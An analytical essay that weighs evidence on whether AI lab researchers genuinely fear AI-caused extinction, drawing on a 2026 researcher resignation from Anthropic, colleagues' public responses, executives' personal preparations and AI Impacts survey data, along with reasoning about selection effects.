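Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of text. He started at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to RMF24's Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

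He left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any shares, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. He would have owned his first shares around the second week of November, days before they began trading. He couldn't have known the exact listing date, but the press already expected a listing that autumn at close to $2 trillion. He hasn't said how many shares he gave up, and he still owns OpenAI shares.

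Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 200 seriously worried researchers would resign publicly just before earning such shares, and that one in 10,000 unworried researchers would. The likelihood ratio is 50, so an observer who started with a 30% probability that Coxon was seriously worried should now put it at 96%. That is a much larger update than any of the labs' pauses could justify, but it applies to only one researcher.

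Coxon's claims about his former colleagues are harder to check. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by 2030, and that many executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press but express fear in private. His account counts against the theory that the warnings are mainly marketing, and he had just given up his main financial reason to protect Anthropic's image.

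This is still one man's report of conversations at a company he had recently joined. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told WIRED he had heard colleagues there use the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time". People who thought AI was powerful but safe could also call the next two years crunch time. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared the pressure to race would make it do so later. He doesn't accuse the company of a particular breach, and he rejects the label of whistleblower.

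Critics suspect a coordinated campaign for rules that would favour the largest companies. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* gives them some support. It reports that Coxon consulted people in the AI safety movement before he spoke out, and that nonprofits in the movement quickly spread his message. He says he had decided on his own to leave before he asked for advice. Robinson hired a public relations firm but says the decision to speak was entirely his, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. Organised publicity can explain why a resignation became widely known, but not why someone would give up his shares.

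Coxon's earlier conduct may be the more useful evidence. A friend had urged him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. He already worried about superintelligence, but he assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if it became necessary. For about three years he did the same work as colleagues who weren't worried, so nobody could have told from his conduct that he was.

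### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

In a public reply, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that senior staff tend to worry about this more than junior ones. In his view, the labs carry on because they are under commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors would take the lead (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

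Marks and Hubinger both still work at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, treats leaving and staying as two responses to the same argument, that if a careful lab stops, a careless one will lead. Coxon no longer found this a good enough reason to stay, but Hubinger, who says Anthropic "is trying its best", still does.

When a safety researcher stays in his job, an observer learns almost nothing about how worried he is, because worry gives him a reason to stay. Suppose Hubinger puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks that his work, compared with that of whoever would replace him, reduces that risk by one part in 100,000. With about 8.2 billion people alive, he would expect to save roughly 8,000 lives by staying. A pretraining researcher who believed that his work added the same amount to the risk should expect to cause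 roughly 8,000 deaths by staying, so worry gives some model builders a reason to leave.

A better test would be whether worried staff move from building models to safety work, and how much pay they give up to do so. Even then, a worried pretraining researcher at Anthropic might stay in that job because he thinks helping a careful lab lead makes the world safer. He is also very well paid, and an observer can't easily tell how much each reason matters, and perhaps he can't either.

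Agreeing with Coxon in public carried some risk. Two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Hubinger admitted that the company had no plan yet for superintelligence. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, so he was unlikely to punish anyone for agreeing publicly. Staff at OpenAI had less reason to feel safe after the company fired three safety researchers in October, whatever its reasons, so their silence since then is harder to interpret.

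### Survival supplies, savings and shares

In 2016 Altman told the *New Yorker* that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, water, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. He said he worried about an engineered virus, an AI that attacks people and nuclear war. Spending his own money is some evidence that he took these risks seriously, but it is weak evidence about AI, because the supplies would help in a pandemic or a war and hardly at all against a superintelligence. They were also cheap for a rich man. In 2023 he told an interviewer that none of it would help if advanced AI went wrong.

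Ilya Sutskever, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing human-level AI, according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. She writes that he worried governments would want the technology badly enough to endanger the people who had made it, so his remark mainly reflects a belief that the technology would be powerful.

Saving for retirement seems a better test, since people who expect the world to end have little use for a pension. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI's safety staff in late 2024, wrote that he couldn't think about how much to save without wondering whether humanity would get that far. In January 2026 Musk also advised people not to bother saving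 for retirement, but his reason was that he expects AI to make everyone too rich to need savings. A decision not to save could therefore reflect either fear or optimism, and interest rates are ambiguous in the same way.

Share sales are no easier to interpret. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares. Some may have wanted to spend the money before a catastrophe, and others may have thought the price was a bubble. But anyone with most of their wealth in one company has good reason to sell some of their shares, whatever they think about AI.

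Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This only slightly weakens the charge that they race only for money, since someone with $20 billion of shares would still keep $4 billion and choose where the other $16 billion went. The pledge is also weak evidence that they fear AI, because people also give away fortunes for unrelated causes, such as curing malaria. Gifts to AI safety groups that criticise Anthropic would be better evidence, especially if made early.

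### What researchers at large believe

Lab employees who speak out could be unusual, so it helps to compare them with the rest of their field. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

The group repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers and asked about the danger in several ways:

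| What the question asked about | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of advanced AI being extremely bad, for example extinction | 5% | 9% |
| AI causing extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5% | 16% |
| The same outcome, because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19% |
| The same outcome from AI within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

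Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The third question covers only one way AI could cause the outcome in the second, so its probability can't be higher, yet its median answer was twice as high. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Mentioning a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine. If a few extra words can double the median answer, an observer shouldn't give much weight to the difference between one lab employee's 5% and another's 10%.

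Extinction also wasn't most respondents' biggest worry, and a researcher can put its probability at 10% and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes. When AI Impacts asked how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, and 73% did for dangerous groups using AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses.

Nolan notes that the survey's 10% is close to Hubinger's figure, but Hubinger was talking about the next decade and the survey question had no deadline, so he is considerably more worried than the typical respondent. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance that everyone dies because of AI at about 50%, according to Dnews' *Παραιτήθηκε επικεφαλής ασφαλείας της OpenAI*, a Greek report.

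### Who joins, who leaves and who answers

Only about one in six of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2022 replied. If those who gave at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to reply as the others, the share among everyone contacted would be 32% rather than 48%. If they were half as likely, it would be 65%.

The labs' staff are an even less typical group. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive job offers, and 300 of them are seriously worried about extinction. If half of the worried ones refuse and everyone else accepts, 18% of the new staff are worried. If 20% of the worried staff and 10% of the others then leave each year, the share falls to 13% after three years, even though nobody has changed their mind. A lab that recruits by talking about safety, as Anthropic does, could have the opposite pattern. If senior people are more concerned, as Marks remarked, the reason may be that experience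 makes researchers more worried, or that worried people founded the company and so hold the senior jobs.

One resignation can't reveal what a lab's leaders believe. Robinson and Coxon quit within weeks of each other, both saying that their employers weren't being careful enough, but they described nearly opposite beliefs among the people they had left. Robinson wrote that OpenAI's approach to safety starts from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise (Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). Coxon thinks that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well and race anyway.
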